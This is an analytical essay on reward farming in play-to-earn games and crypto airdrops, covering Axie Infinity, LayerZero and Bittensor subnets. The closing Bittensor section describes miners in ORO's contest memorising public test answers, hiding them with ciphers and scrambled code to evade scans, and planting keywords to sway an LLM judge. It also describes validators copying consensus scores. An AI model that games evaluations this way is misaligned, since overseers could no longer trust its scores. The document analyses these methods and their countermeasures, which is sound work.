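In August 2022, Sky Mavis moved SLP rewards to a newer version of Axie Infinity called Origin (later Origins). BitPinas' *SLP Rewards Removed in Axie Infinity Classic (V2), Added in Axie Origin* reports that players could not turn their rewards into tokens for the first 30 days, while the studio watched for abuse.

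Sky Mavis ended SLP rewards in Axie Origins on 7 January 2026. BitPinas' *Sky Mavis Halts SLP Rewards in Axie Origins to Curb Bot Farming* quotes a letter from the studio's lead of growth, Jaatster. Jaatster writes that the player base had shrunk while rewards for ranked battles stayed the same, and that people were using bots to collect them at the higher ranks. In Axie Infinity's *Lunacian Lounge Episode 2 Recap*, a team member called Cruise says farming was accelerating so fast that another month's delay would have endangered the studio's plans. Sky Mavis also announced a version of AXS tied to the player's account.

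Jeff Zirlin, a co-founder of the studio, seemed to contradict this when he said that players had destroyed 250 million more SLP than they created in 2025. Both statements can be true if farming sped up late in the year. The net reduction for the whole year was also roughly equal to one day's growth in early 2022, when the stock was growing by about 240 million SLP a day.

The recap also mentions an "oversupply" of 12 million Axies. Naavik had counted 11.3 million in existence in June 2022, so 12 million is more likely the total than the surplus.

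Ending the rewards did not restore the price. Hupp (2026), in *Smooth Love Potion Trading 9.5% Lower Over Last Week (SLP)*, reported a price of $0.0005 on 5 June, about one seven-hundredth of its peak.

### How much of the collapse was exploitation?

The price of a reward token can fall because the game issues too many tokens, too few new buyers arrive, or players exploit the system. Each cause needs a different remedy. A designer can fix oversupply by giving out fewer tokens as rewards. Catching cheats won't fix it if honest players are already creating too many, and neither measure creates demand.

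Exploitation alone could explain the imbalance of February 2022 only if bots and other cheats had collected three quarters of all new SLP. The known cases are much smaller. In 2021 Sky Mavis banned 30,000 Axies belonging to accounts that had abused the limit on daily battles, enough for 10,000 teams, when the game had around 2 million daily players. The studio surely missed other cheats.

In October 2021, Sky Mavis stopped paying SLP to accounts with a rating below 800 because it had found evidence of bots among them, according to BitPinas' *Axie Infinity Update*. In February 2022, it restored a small reward for these accounts, saying that its bot detection had improved, while cutting almost everyone else's rewards. This suggests that Sky Mavis did not think bots were the main cause of its crisis.

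The cut-off may also have driven away honest players. Ratings depend on results against others, so when the weakest players leave, those just above them start losing more often. Naavik modelled this and estimated that a player rated 1,200 in November 2021 would have dropped to about 950 by June 2022 without playing any worse.

The lack of new buyers probably did more damage than bots, though its effect is hard to separate from that of over-issue. In Cardtable's sixth month, the drop in arrivals alone would have lowered the price from 15 cents to 5.6 cents, and the growing stock lowered it further to 3.4 cents. The clearest evidence from Axie is from 2025, when players destroyed more SLP than they created and the token remained nearly worthless. Leftover stock from earlier years was part of the reason, but it would have mattered less if many people had wanted SLP.

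By then exploitation had become a more plausible problem. The same number of bots takes a larger share of the rewards when there are fewer honest players, and weaker competition makes it easier for a bot to reach the highest-paying ranks. Still, the account comes from the studio, which had other reasons to stop paying. Jaatster wrote in the letter that changing the game's design would have been the ideal solution, but the studio had paused new features for Origins to work on other projects.

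### Did the players game Axie?

Most players earned SLP by following the rules. Lai and colleagues sorted 9.4 million addresses into seven groups by their blockchain activity. About 70% were "dabblers" who did very little, and another 30% were "SLP farmers" who mainly collected the token. Addresses other than the dabblers claimed an average of 3,123 SLP at a time, about three times the maximum that Lai and colleagues thought an account could earn from computer opponents alone. Their owners must have won much of it in battles with other players.

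Only 0.44% of the addresses were in the group labeled "normal players" in the study. The label is misleading, because members of this group bred and traded Axies and transferred at least 208 of them on average, which suggests that they were lending out teams. Someone who borrowed three Axies would count as a farmer, even if they loved the game.

Players who won battles and sold the SLP they earned were also serving one of the studio's declared aims. Sky Mavis said it believed in "empowering players and giving them economic opportunities", and its website advertised the game as play-to-earn.

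The counterargument is that the studio also needed people to value the game, and paying for wins couldn't ensure that. In a May 2021 Twitter poll by Zirlin, nearly half of respondents chose the economy as their favourite thing about Axie, and only 15% chose the gameplay. Roberts (2022) argues in *Axie Infinity flamed out* that the developers caused this by concentrating on tokens instead of making the game fun. If so, players who treated the game as a job were responding sensibly to what Sky Mavis had built.

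The rules forbade one person from using several accounts at once, so doing so was gaming by any definition, but they also made it profitable. An account with three to nine Axies got enough energy for 20 paid battles a day, so splitting nine Axies among three accounts raised the daily total from 20 battles to 60. Each account also had its own daily allowance of SLP from tasks and computer opponents. Caps and floors created the same weakness in Cardtable's rewards. In February 2022 Sky Mavis said it was working on a more linear energy scale to remove the incentive to split Axies among accounts.

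Players gamed parts of Axie, but its economy would have failed even if nobody had. The game paid honest players more SLP than anyone needed, and demand for SLP depended on a growth rate that no game could sustain.

### The Ponzi charge

The operator of a Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with money from later ones and falsely presents the payments as profits. McGuinness suggests that any game that charges people to enter and then pays them to play may inevitably share some features of one, though he calls the comparison subjective.

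Cardtable illustrates the resemblance. If deck-makers sell at cost and players sell their tokens each month, someone who joined in month 1 paid $31 for a deck and had earned $69 by the end of month 7, while someone who joined in month 4 paid $71 and had earned $18. The early player's profit came from people who arrived later or who bought tokens hoping that others would arrive. Gao, Li and colleagues cite research by Alam on trades between SLP and ether, which found that 1% of wallets had made 60.1% of the profits. Alam attributed this to high payoffs in the game's early stages.

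Sky Mavis disclosed this dependence in its white paper, which Stone and colleagues quote. The company wrote that the economy would at first be "dependent on growth and new entrants", like any start-up, and that money would later come from outside, including from advertisers, charities and governments experimenting with a basic income. This disclosure makes Axie different from a classic fraud, but it doesn't help the last people to join.

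Entry fees and earnings can coexist if some people pay for pleasure. Stone and colleagues compare a sustainable game to a carnival, where visitors happily pay for the rides and don't expect to go home richer. Their money can pay the staff for as long as they keep coming. If a tenth of Cardtable's players spent $20 a month on decorations, the game could pay out an average of $2 per player a month indefinitely without any newcomers, but it could not pay everybody a living wage.

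This answers McGuinness's general claim, but it is a weak defence of Axie in 2021. The game had few visitors of that kind, and about 90% of its community treasury's income came from breeding fees, which depended on demand for new Axies. Stone and colleagues also doubted that advertisers would pay much to reach players who mostly lived in low-income countries.

### Twelve play-to-earn games

In *NFT Games*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether players of 12 NFT games made money by trading the items they used. They collected every sale from each game's start to June 2023, or March 2023 for Axie, and compared each price with the item's previous sale price. They found that players who traded lost money on average in nine of the 12 games.

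Gao and colleagues count nine of the 12 entries as showing losses, but only five have a negative average. Of the other four, two have a negative median and two have a loss as the most common result. The entries also leave out one game that had closed and count another twice because it has two kinds of item. One of the five with a negative average is Decentraland, a virtual world where the average trade in land lost $213 but the median trade gained $296, evidently because a few very large losses outweighed many gains.

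The study reports an average gain of $196.93 per Axie trade, but this can't be right, because its own figures imply an average resale price of only about $9. It lists 12.2 million Axie trades at an average price of $203.43, or about $2.48 billion in total. First sales account for about $2.43 billion of this, which leaves some $43 million for 4.8 million resales.

Gao and colleagues also count the full price of every Axie's first sale as profit for the developer. But players had paid to breed most Axies, so much of that profit went to players, and breeding costs made it smaller than the full sale price.

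The study also excludes what players earned by playing, on the grounds that SLP was worth only about 2.7 cents, against $203 for an Axie. But at that price an account earning 75 SLP a day would have made $203 in about 100 days, and far sooner in the summer of 2021. The study therefore provides evidence about trading in game items, but little about whether playing paid.

Its other findings depend less on these choices. In four games, a single wallet held more than half of the items, though some of these wallets may belong to the developers. Prices and trading rose around promotions and news, but prices returned to roughly their earlier level, usually within one week and always within two.

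Gao and colleagues propose that games give buyers additional NFTs as an incentive, and in their simulations this raises players' trading profits by 14% to 299%. The simulations assume that each item has a basic value that nothing in the game affects, and that the game will always buy items back at that value. Under those assumptions, a game can issue as many incentives as it likes without lowering prices, and Sky Mavis could have kept paying its players.

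## How farmers and designers adapt to each other

A designer who catches farmers exploiting a reward rule will usually change it, and the farmers will then look for a way to exploit the new one. How much they collect before each rule change depends on how fast the exploit spreads among them.

### From one farmer to thousands

Dan had to write a script and risk $40 in fees on a guess that Cardtable would count purchases. People who copy him don't have to guess, and those who buy ready-made software don't have to write a script either.

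Evolutionary game theory describes the copying with the replicator equation. Let *x* be the share of a population that farms, and let *g* be how much more a farmer earns than someone who doesn't farm. The constant *k* sets how readily people switch. The share then changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *k x*(1 − *x*)*g*

The factor *x*(1 − *x*) is small when there are few farmers to copy or few people left to convert. If *x* is zero, it stays at zero however well farming would pay, so the equation describes how farming spreads by imitation but not how someone first discovers it.

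Suppose Cardtable now divides a pool of $20,000 equally each week among all addresses that reach a set amount of activity. It has 1,000 honest players. Another 10,000 people could each farm it with one address, at a cost of $5 a week. In the first week, 100 of them do. In the table, the share updates once a week with *k* = 0.1, and Cardtable halves the pool in week 11.

| Week | Pool | Farmers | Reward per address | Farmer's profit |
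|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | 100 | $18.18 | $13.18 |
| 3 | $20,000 | 484 | $13.48 | $8.48 |
| 5 | $20,000 | 1,327 | $8.60 | $3.60 |
| 7 | $20,000 | 2,071 | $6.51 | $1.51 |
| 10 | $20,000 | 2,635 | $5.50 | $0.50 |
| 11 | $10,000 | 2,733 | $2.68 | −$2.32 |
| 13 | $10,000 | 1,931 | $3.41 | −$1.59 |
| 16 | $10,000 | 1,376 | $4.21 | −$0.79 |

If Cardtable had kept the larger pool, the number of farmers would have settled at 3,000, because each of the 4,000 claimants would then have received $5, which is what farming costs. Honest players would have received $5 each instead of the $20 they would have had without any farmers. The farmers would have collected the other $15,000 and spent all of it on costs. If somebody had then sold software that cut the weekly cost to $2, the number of farmers would have grown to 9,000, and each honest player would have received $2.

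Real farmers leave faster than the table suggests, because everyone can read an announcement at the same time. On 1 May 2024, the blockchain messaging service LayerZero took a snapshot, which recorded activity up to a cut-off date to determine who qualified for its airdrop. Within days, traffic fell from about 300,000 transactions a day to about 150,000, according to DL News' *LayerZero warns sybil airdrop farmers to self-report or ‘receive nothing’*. The property-trading service Parcl lost 67% of its deposits after its airdrop in April 2024. DL News attributes such falls to farmers moving their money to projects that have yet to pay out.

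### Managers, scholars and toolmakers

Axie's rules allowed each person one account, so an owner with 30 Axies needed nine other players to use them all. Owners, called managers, lent teams to players, called scholars, for a share of the winnings. When SLP was worth 30 cents, an account could earn $45 a day, so a manager who took half would have recovered the cost of a $1,000 team in about 45 days.

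Scholarships were a form of farming that Sky Mavis permitted. They let a manager earn from many accounts without a single Sybil, much as Dan might by renting other people's credentials. The studio also left part of the policing to managers. According to BitPinas' *42,000 Axies Banned Over Multi-Account Abuse*, the game's developers suggest that managers quiz applicants on the terms of service and interview them by video to make sure that each scholar has only one account.

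The arrangement left scholars dependent on whoever owned the team. Killscreen's *How a Cooperative Worked Inside Axie Infinity in Cuba* (2026) describes an alternative. The artist Nestor Siré and the anthropologist Steffen Köhn bought a team, made Cuban players its co-owners and split the earnings 60/40.

Sky Mavis changed its attitude toward scholars within 16 months. In October 2024 it introduced pages where scholars could find managers and a tool for lending and monitoring Axies. Axie Infinity's official history described this as "reviving the iconic scholar-manager rental model". According to an Axie Infinity recap, Zirlin told players early in 2026 that scholars would have to "graduate" into collectors to get the best terms, because the studio wanted to reward long-term contribution over "industrial farming".

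Airdrop farmers divide the work between people who write the software and people who run it. Halaburda, Livshits and Yaish (2024), in *Platform Building with Fake Users*, point out that a specialist can use the same account-management routines for any number of identities, whereas an ordinary user who wants a second account has to build up its history by hand. They also cite industry reports of farmers whose programs randomise what each address does. People use many accounts to collect rewards outside blockchains too. The paper mentions one person who earned $194,800 in referral bonuses from the delivery company DoorDash with 487 accounts, or $400 per account.

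A toolmaker gets paid whether or not its customers' farms succeed, and it can help all of them evade a new check with a single update. But customers who run the same program may leave similar traces, so a designer who recognises one of them can use those traces to look for the others.

### Searching the ledger for farms

Liu and Zhu, in *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops*, look for two kinds of evidence that several addresses belong to one owner. They group addresses that did similar things on a service, such as sending similar amounts. They consider this too weak on its own, because many honest users may have followed the same online tutorial. So they also trace where the addresses got their money. A farmer may pass tokens along a chain of addresses or fund them all from one treasury.

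Early farmers made little effort to avoid this. Luo and colleagues found that in 83 of the 150 farms that users reported to Hop, a single address had funded more than 80% of the others. A more careful farmer can fund each address with a separate withdrawal from an exchange, which looks the same as an honest customer's withdrawal, and use software to vary the timing and amounts.

Luo and colleagues' later data, from 198 farms reported to LayerZero, show that these farmers still behaved very regularly. Only a third of the farms counted as highly uniform when the number of transactions per address could differ by up to five, compared with two thirds at Hop with a tolerance of two. This drop is weak evidence that farmers learned to vary their behavior, because LayerZero addresses made about 129 transactions each, far more than Hop's, so a difference of five is tiny. With a tolerance of ten, nearly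 two thirds of the LayerZero farms qualified. However, the data include only farms that somebody spotted, and less regular ones may have escaped notice.

Screening becomes less fair to honest users as farmers leave. Suppose a test catches 80% of farmers' addresses and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If farmers own 3,000 of 10,000 addresses, the test flags 2,400 of theirs and 350 honest ones, so 13% of the flagged addresses are honest. If farmers own only 500 of the 10,000, it flags 400 of theirs and 475 honest ones, so most of the flagged addresses are honest.

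Few designers publish their mistakes, but the developers of Guild of Guardians, another game that pays players in tokens, have done so. *Asset Transfer Exploit Update* (2024) reports that they flagged 65 accounts on their October leaderboards, then cleared 20 after checking more of the accounts' play against transfers on the blockchain. Almost a third of the accusations were therefore wrong, or at least too weak to uphold. The 20 cleared players had to wait until 27 November for their rewards, and the developers permanently banned the other 45 accounts. Another notice, *Full House Leaderboard GOG’s Economy Protection*, reports that abuse of multiple accounts had kept increasing over recent months, and that the developers would extend enforcement from leaderboard players to all players.

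Screens also miss many farmers. Arbitrum's organizers excluded about 135,000 addresses before its airdrop, but by one estimate that Halaburda and colleagues cite, nearly half of the addresses that received tokens shared an owner with another recipient address. Some of those owners were surely ordinary people with two or three wallets. But almost 22% of the recipient addresses belonged to clusters of 20 or more, which are harder to explain innocently.

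### Secret rules, several rounds and late payment

When an issuer rewards past activity under a secret rule, farmers can't target the rule exactly, so they do a little of everything. LayerZero's published screening methods included looking for people who had created worthless NFTs or sent many low-value transactions across many blockchains. Luo and colleagues found that the number of suspicious chains of transfers on LayerZero jumped after it announced an airdrop in December 2023, while the average amount per transfer fell. Farmers didn't know what would count, so they spread their money over many small transactions.

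Secrecy also hurts honest users. Ruth can't tell whether one more purchase would qualify her, and if she is rejected, she can't check whether the designer applied the rule correctly. A beginner who tries a service with small sums may also look like a spammer. Specialists cope better with uncertainty because they can spread the risk over hundreds of addresses and learn from each airdrop which guesses were right.

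Paying in several rounds gives people, including farmers, a reason to stay after the first. DL News reported that the exchange Jupiter and the Ethereum service EigenLayer chose this in 2024. If Cardtable had paid $25 per address in June and promised another $25 in December to addresses that bought one card a month, Dan would have spent $24 in fees across his 40 addresses to collect another $1,000. Several rounds deter him only if the activity in between is expensive to fake. The first payout also shows him which of his addresses passed, so he can copy those for the second. Ruth receives half her reward six months late and again has to share the pool with him.

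A delay by itself hardly hurts a farmer with savings. If Dan could earn 20% a year elsewhere, a $50 reward that arrived a year late would be worth about $42 to him today, and his cost is still $1. Players who need the money suffer most from the delay. But it gives the designer time to investigate before the tokens are gone. In spring 2026, for example, the Axie team checked the rankings after each stage of a season before paying anyone.

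### Deposits that a cheat can lose

A deposit makes it costly to get caught. Let *w* be the reward, *c* the cost of qualifying, *p* the chance that the designer catches a farmer's address, and *D* a deposit that the owner then forfeits. The expected profit per address is

(1 − *p*)*w* − *pD* − *c*

Farming stops paying when the deposit *D* exceeds [(1 − *p*)*w* − *c*]/*p*, where *p* is the share of farmers' addresses the designer catches, *w* is the reward and *c* is the farmer's cost. With a reward of $50 and a cost of $1, a designer who catches half of the addresses needs a deposit above $48, while one who catches a tenth needs a deposit above $440.

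Honest players must put up the same deposit. If the designer wrongly flags 2% of them, each loses an average of $1.96 with the smaller deposit and $9.80 with the larger one, counting the lost reward. Many couldn't spare $440 for the larger deposit at all. A designer who is worse at telling farmers from honest players therefore needs a larger deposit, which does more harm to honest players.

A team of Axies worked like a deposit, because a team had once cost more than $1,000 and a ban made a player's Axies unusable. Farmers saved money by passing the same Axies between accounts, so that one team could qualify for several leaderboard rewards. Players call this juggling, and Axie Infinity's rules now forbid it. At Hop, one sum of money could similarly be moved from address to address to qualify each one.

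The bans also hit the wrong people. After the wave of bans that BitPinas put at 42,000 Axies, Sky Mavis found an error in its detection algorithm and released the Axies it had wrongly banned. It also released Axies that their owners had sold on the marketplace before that wave, so the bans had apparently punished some buyers for what earlier owners had done. A manager could also lose a team because of what a scholar did. Axie players can appeal, but they have to provide evidence that they broke no rule or that the ban was a mistake.

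### LayerZero's offer to farmers

LayerZero tried to get farmers to identify themselves. Two days after its snapshot, it gave them 14 days to hand over their addresses in return for 15% of their intended allocation, "no questions asked". Those who stayed silent and got caught would receive nothing.

Under the rule in Luo and colleagues' model, a farmer who can keep 15% of his expected payout by confessing gains from doing so only if his chance of being caught is above 85%. If he expects $200 from each of 100 addresses, confessing guarantees him $3,000, but staying silent with a 70% chance of being caught brings $6,000 on average.

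This assumes he cares only about the average. If LayerZero would catch all his addresses or none, he is choosing between a certain $3,000 and a 70% chance of nothing, and many people would take the $3,000. For someone who values money by its square root, a common way to model risk aversion, the threshold drops to 1 − √0.15, or about 61%.

It also treats *p* as fixed, whereas in Luo and colleagues' full model each confession raises it. Suppose *p* is 60% if nobody confesses and rises steadily to 100% if everyone does. At 60%, farmers do better to stay silent. Once more than 62.5% have confessed, *p* passes 85% and the rest should confess too. The same offer can therefore lead nobody or everybody to confess, depending on what farmers expect each other to do.

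An honest user with several wallets faced the same decision. If she thought LayerZero would almost certainly mistake her for a farmer, she would do better to confess falsely and keep 15%. Her confession might then mislead LayerZero in its search for real farmers.

LayerZero next offered a bounty to people who reported farms. The 198 reported groups that Luo and colleagues studied contained 7,681 addresses, an average of about 39 each. At $200 per address, a group of that size would forfeit about $7,800, so a bounty hunter who received a tenth would earn about $780 for exposing it. Exposing someone with two addresses would earn $40. Hunters therefore have reason to pursue large farms and ignore small ones. They also have reason to file weak reports if wrong accusations carry no penalty. Luo and colleagues don't report how many farmers confessed or how many accusations LayerZero rejected, so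 we can't tell from their data whether the model predicted farmers' choices.

Blockworks' *Are crypto airdrops falling out of fashion?* reports that in June LayerZero asked recipients to donate $0.10 to Ethereum development in exchange for its token, which fell 30% in a day. Blockworks found that other recent tokens had also lost about 30%, whether or not their issuers had used an airdrop, so the fall doesn't show that farmers met the donation requirement and then sold. DL News' *How Sybil attackers ruin the golden age of airdrops*, from the same month, still listed LayerZero among the recent targets of "industrial-scale" Sybil attackers, but didn't estimate how much they had collected.

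### Axie's account-bound token

Sky Mavis tried to make farmed rewards harder to sell. On 21 January 2026, two weeks after ending SLP rewards in Origins, it began paying the game's season prizes in bonded AXS (bAXS), each backed by one AXS. According to Axie Infinity's *Origins S16 is LIVE!*, the aim is to discourage "farm and dump" behaviour. Players can spend bAXS at full value on breeding and upgrading Axies or stake it (lock it up to earn rewards), but they can't transfer it to another account. To sell it, they must first convert it into ordinary AXS and pay a fee that depends on their Axie Score, a measure of reputation.

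Binding the token to an account prevents a farmer from sending the winnings of a hundred bots to one account with a high score and paying the lowest fee. Each bot now needs a good score of its own to get a low fee. But the fee has to be very high to stop a cheap bot. If an account costs $5 a season to run and wins $50 worth of bAXS, farming remains profitable until the fee reaches 90%. A farmer might also avoid the fee by using bAXS to breed Axies and selling them, although the cheapest Axies were worth only about $2.

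Some honest players pay the fee too. Newcomers start with little reputation, as in Friedman and Resnick's model, where strangers are treated worse until they establish one. Scholars get worse terms than collectors because someone who plays to pay the rent has to convert prizes to cash and loses part of each one, whereas a wealthier player can keep the full value by spending it in the game. Sky Mavis had not yet announced the fees when the first season began, so nobody could work out what a prize was worth in cash.

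There is little evidence on whether bAXS reduced automated play. DL News' *Axie Infinity token jumps 123% as game devs push major rewards change* reports that bots had taken over the game by then, but gives no count to compare with later ones. In April 2026, *Axie Infinity Origins Season 17 Rolls Out Enhancements and Updates* reported that the developers had recently banned 241 accounts permanently for multi-accounting. The bans could mean that farming had continued or that detection had improved, and they may not all have involved bots, since a person can run two accounts without one.

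Even a clear drop in bots would be hard to attribute to bAXS, because two earlier changes had already reduced the incentive to run them. SLP rewards had ended, and two seasons before bAXS arrived, the studio had cut the number of players who earned leaderboard prizes from 15,000 to 2,000, according to Axie Infinity. That left most low-ranking bots with no leaderboard prize to win. A useful test would use the same detection method on the seasons before and after each change and compare the share of accounts flagged.

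The rise in AXS's price doesn't show that bots won fewer prizes, because investors expected fewer tokens to reach the market, and that would have raised the price even if bots had won every prize. The rise also didn't last. DL News' figures imply a price of about $1.05 before the rally and $2.35 after it. By September, BlockchainGamer.biz's *Axie Vibeathon launches on 1st September with $18,000 prize pool* valued 20,000 bAXS at roughly $18,000, or 90 cents each.

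Sky Mavis has since planned to charge for earning as well as for selling. In a new part of the game, landowners would use up a resource to earn bAXS. They could buy it, or wait about five days for their land to produce enough for one day of earning at full speed, according to Axie Infinity's *Atia's Lab Log Entry #4*. This would raise the cost of each bot, but honest players would also have to pay or wait.

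### When farmers are worth paying

Halaburda and colleagues argue that shutting farmers out can hurt a platform and its honest users. Their paper grew out of a model by Yaish and Livshits, first titled *TierDrop*, in which farmers attract honest users by making a platform busier. The revised version makes the stricter assumption that farmers get nothing from the service and are worth nothing to it as users, so they can help only through the work they do to qualify.

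In the model, a platform can buy an amount *A* of some useful activity, such as deposits that make trading cheaper. The service is worth *v*(*A*) to the user it suits best, and less to others, down to *v*(*A*) − 1. Users join if the service is worth at least the platform's fee to them. Farmers can supply each unit of activity at a lower cost than honest users can. A fixed payment per unit doesn't work, because farmers stay away if it is below their cost and open accounts without limit if it is above. With a shared pool, farmers enter until the payment per unit falls to their cost, as they did at Cardtable, so the platform gets its activity at the lowest available price.

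In one of the paper's examples, *v* is 1.2 without any extra activity. The platform does best by charging a fee of 0.6, which 60% of potential users accept, so it earns 0.36 per potential user. If farmers supply activity at 0.2 per unit, the platform buys about 1.8 units. This raises *v* to 2.2, and the platform can charge 1.2 and still attract everyone. After paying the farmers, it keeps 0.84 per potential user. Honest users also gain. Someone who valued the service at 0.3 above the old fee now values it at 0.7 above the new one. If the platform screened out all farmers, it would have to pay honest users 0.8 per unit. Even the first unit would add revenue at a rate of only 0.72, so the platform would buy none.

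The result holds only if the activity is separate from ordinary use of the service, it improves the service for honest users, and farmers are its cheapest suppliers. Halaburda and colleagues accept that rewards for signing up, logging in or trading to create volume do not meet these conditions. The result therefore covers Mira's deposit at Cardtable but not Dan's purchases or the spam on LayerZero.

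Farmers may not always have the lowest cost of qualifying. If honest users can qualify for less with the account they already have, the platform can keep out some farmers by limiting the size of the reward pool. Suppose 1,000 honest users can each qualify once for $1, farmers can qualify for $3 per address, and the pool is split equally among claims. A pool of $2,000 pays each user $2 and attracts no farmers. A pool of $9,000 pays for 3,000 claims at $3 each, 2,000 of them from farmers, and is worth offering only if the platform wants that much activity.

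Halaburda and colleagues also consider farmers who do worse work than honest users. A review by someone who has never used the product, for instance, may be worth very little. Screening then makes sense if the loss in quality outweighs the saving, and they recommend excluding only the claims that cost more than they contribute, not every farmer. They leave open how farmers' sales affect the token's price, an effect that could cancel the gain.

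The model is a sound argument against treating all farmers as thieves, but it assumes that each claim delivers a real unit of activity, so that what is measured always matches what the designer wants. Designers find that condition the hardest to meet. Hop came close in one part of its airdrop, which paid people for supplying liquidity. Luo and colleagues note that addresses Hop had disqualified as Sybils for their transfers still received these rewards. The payment depended only on how much money somebody had supplied and for how long, so a farmer gained nothing by splitting a deposit between addresses.

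## Token contests that pay for machine-learning work

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays some participants to do machine-learning work and others to judge it. It needs judges because the quality of an AI model can't be read from a ledger, as the amount of liquidity somebody had supplied could be for Hop. Members of both groups have collected tokens without doing their jobs.

Bittensor consists of separate contests called subnets, each with its own task and scoring rules. "Miners" submit models, answers or updates to a model in training, and "validators" test and score what the miners submit. The network creates new tokens, called TAO, and distributes them according to the scores. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) reports that miners received 41% of a subnet's new tokens, validators and their backers another 41%, and the subnet's owner 18%. A subnet owner whose test is flawed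 gets misleading scores, as an AI company would, but also pays the people who exploit the flaw.

### From scores to payments

A validator's influence depends on its stake, which includes tokens that other holders have delegated to it. For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake have met or exceeded, and cuts any higher score to that ceiling. Suppose validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake score a miner at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The ceiling is 0.3, so the third validator can't raise a friend's pay by giving a score above that. The network then adds up each miner's scores, weighted by stake, and pays miners in proportion to their totals.

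Validators earn money by supporting miners who do well. Leaving out a step that smooths payments over time, validator *j* earns

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ × *S*ⱼ*w*ⱼᵢ / (Σₖ *S*ₖ*w*ₖᵢ)

Here *I*ᵢ is miner *i*'s share of the miners' reward, *S*ⱼ is validator *j*'s stake, and *w*ⱼᵢ is the score validator *j* gave miner *i*, after the cut. A validator earns nothing extra by scoring a miner above the ceiling and earns less by scoring below it, so its most profitable report is the ceiling itself, whatever it thinks of the miner.

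### Validators who copy

*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Bittensor's developer Opentensor, proves this for a single round, assuming that a validator's report doesn't change what miners earn. Since scores are public, a validator can skip the testing and report the latest consensus. Opentensor had seen validators do this and earn at least as much as those who tested.

Suppose three validators have equal stakes and two miners are equally good. Anna and Ben test the miners, and chance errors push their scores in opposite directions. Carl tests nothing and copies last round's ceilings, which were 0.5 for both miners.

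| Validator | Scores reported | Scores after the cut | Share of validators' reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 32.1% |
| Ben | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 32.1% |
| Carl | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 35.7% |

Carl earns 11% more than Anna or Ben and has no testing costs.

Opentensor's remedy is to keep the scores secret for a while. Each validator first publishes a code computed from its scores and a random number, then later reveals the scores and the number. Nobody can work out the scores from the code, and the validator can't switch to different scores afterwards because they wouldn't match it. Without the random number, identical scores would always produce the same code, which a copier could learn to recognise.

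Hiding recent scores leaves a validator who copies with only old ones, which hurts the copier only if the right scores have changed. In the paper's proof, a coin toss decides in each round which of two sets of scores is right, so last round's set is wrong half the time. If a wrong report costs a validator ε, copying loses ε/2 per round on average, and testing is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If the same miners stay on top for weeks, hiding the scores for a few hours makes little difference.

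Opentensor simulated the remedy with past scores from 30 subnets, adding an imaginary validator that held 5% of the stake and always copied the latest visible consensus. With delays of up to about 23 hours, the copier's earnings per token staked fell below the median validator's on 20 subnets, but never on the other ten. The copier could instead delegate its tokens to a working validator, which would keep 18% of the proceeds, so copying is more profitable as long as it earns more than 82% of the median. It did so on every subnet, and still earned about 95% of the median on five that the paper singles out as poor ones for copying.

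Longer delays also harm new miners, who may lose their places before validators' scores for them take effect. But the simulation may understate the benefits of secrecy, because some of the past scores probably came from copiers. That would make the consensus steadier, and so easier to copy, than if all validators had tested independently.

Some work, such as a generated picture, has no correct answer to check scores against. For such work, the paper suggests peer prediction. One version pays two validators the rate at which they agree about the same piece of work, minus the rate at which they agree about unrelated pieces. If both call everything good, both rates are 100% and they earn nothing. If two careful validators agree on 90% of shared pieces and 50% of unrelated ones, they earn 0.4 per shared piece. A validator who could see the other's reports first would match all of them and earn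 0.5, so this method also needs reports to be kept secret.

### Miners who memorised the test

ORO runs a subnet where miners submit shopping programs that can call language models. A typical task is to find a black waist bag for under $20 from a shop rated at least 4.5 stars. Almost everything known about the contest comes from ORO. It offers training environments and data to AI developers, so it benefits if the contest appears to produce real ability.

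ORO's Schilbe writes in *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* that within weeks of the launch, programs that did no shopping dominated the rankings. The test problems were public, so miners had found the right products in advance and stored the answers in their code. These programs scored over 90%, and their recorded reasoning was a single word, "Processing." When ORO started scanning submissions for stored answers, some miners disguised the answers with a simple cipher. Others planted keywords from the test in their code and in their instructions to the language models.

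ORO then split the contest into two stages. Programs must first qualify on public problems, and those that succeed compete in a daily race on problems no miner has seen. ORO also had a separate language model judge each program's recorded steps. According to its *Changelog*, ORO multiplied the program's score by a number between 0.3 and 1, depending on how genuine the reasoning looked. A program that used stored answers to solve 90% of the problems could therefore score as low as 27%.

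Schilbe reports that in the first three races, programs that did well on the public problems also did well on the hidden ones, and takes this to confirm that they were "genuinely reasoning". But according to the changelog, cheating programs in the fourth race had scrambled and compressed parts of their code to get past the scans. ORO also dropped two of its judge models because a bias of about 25 to 29 points made a program's rank depend on when its owner had submitted it.

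Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive*, examined one winning program closely and found about 1,850 lines of ordinary code that carried out a fixed search strategy. The program called a language model only to classify the request, score possible matches and describe the recommendation. Most top programs worked in a similar way. Keeping the problems hidden had made stored answers useless, but a good score still didn't show that a language model was choosing the program's actions.

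Whether this was gaming depends on which of ORO's aims we judge it by. Schilbe says the aim was to build the best shopping agent, and by that standard these programs succeeded. The top one solved 77.3% of 75 held-out problems, compared with 64.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. But Bansal and colleagues also wanted records of language models choosing their own searches, to use as training data. Only a small minority of the 12,000 to 27,000 records the contest produced each day showed a model doing so.

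They are considering a scoring change that would favour programs in which the language model issues the search commands itself. This would pay some miners to submit programs that shop less well. Miners might also be able to comply easily without changing much, since their code could choose the search and tell the model to request it.

Bansal and colleagues used some of the suitable records to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and report that its success rate rose from 18.0% to 42.7%. The whole gain can't be attributed to the contest data, because the training also used examples produced by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the 18.0% comes from an earlier paper that gave the model fewer tools.

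### Later changes to the contest

ORO has since replaced the shopping test. According to ORO's *FAQ*, programs now shop in generated environments that mark each task either right or wrong. The scoring it describes has no multiplier for reasoning. For a time ORO reviewed every qualifier's code, partly by hand, before the race counted, but it ended these reviews in September 2026 and now relies on checks at submission.

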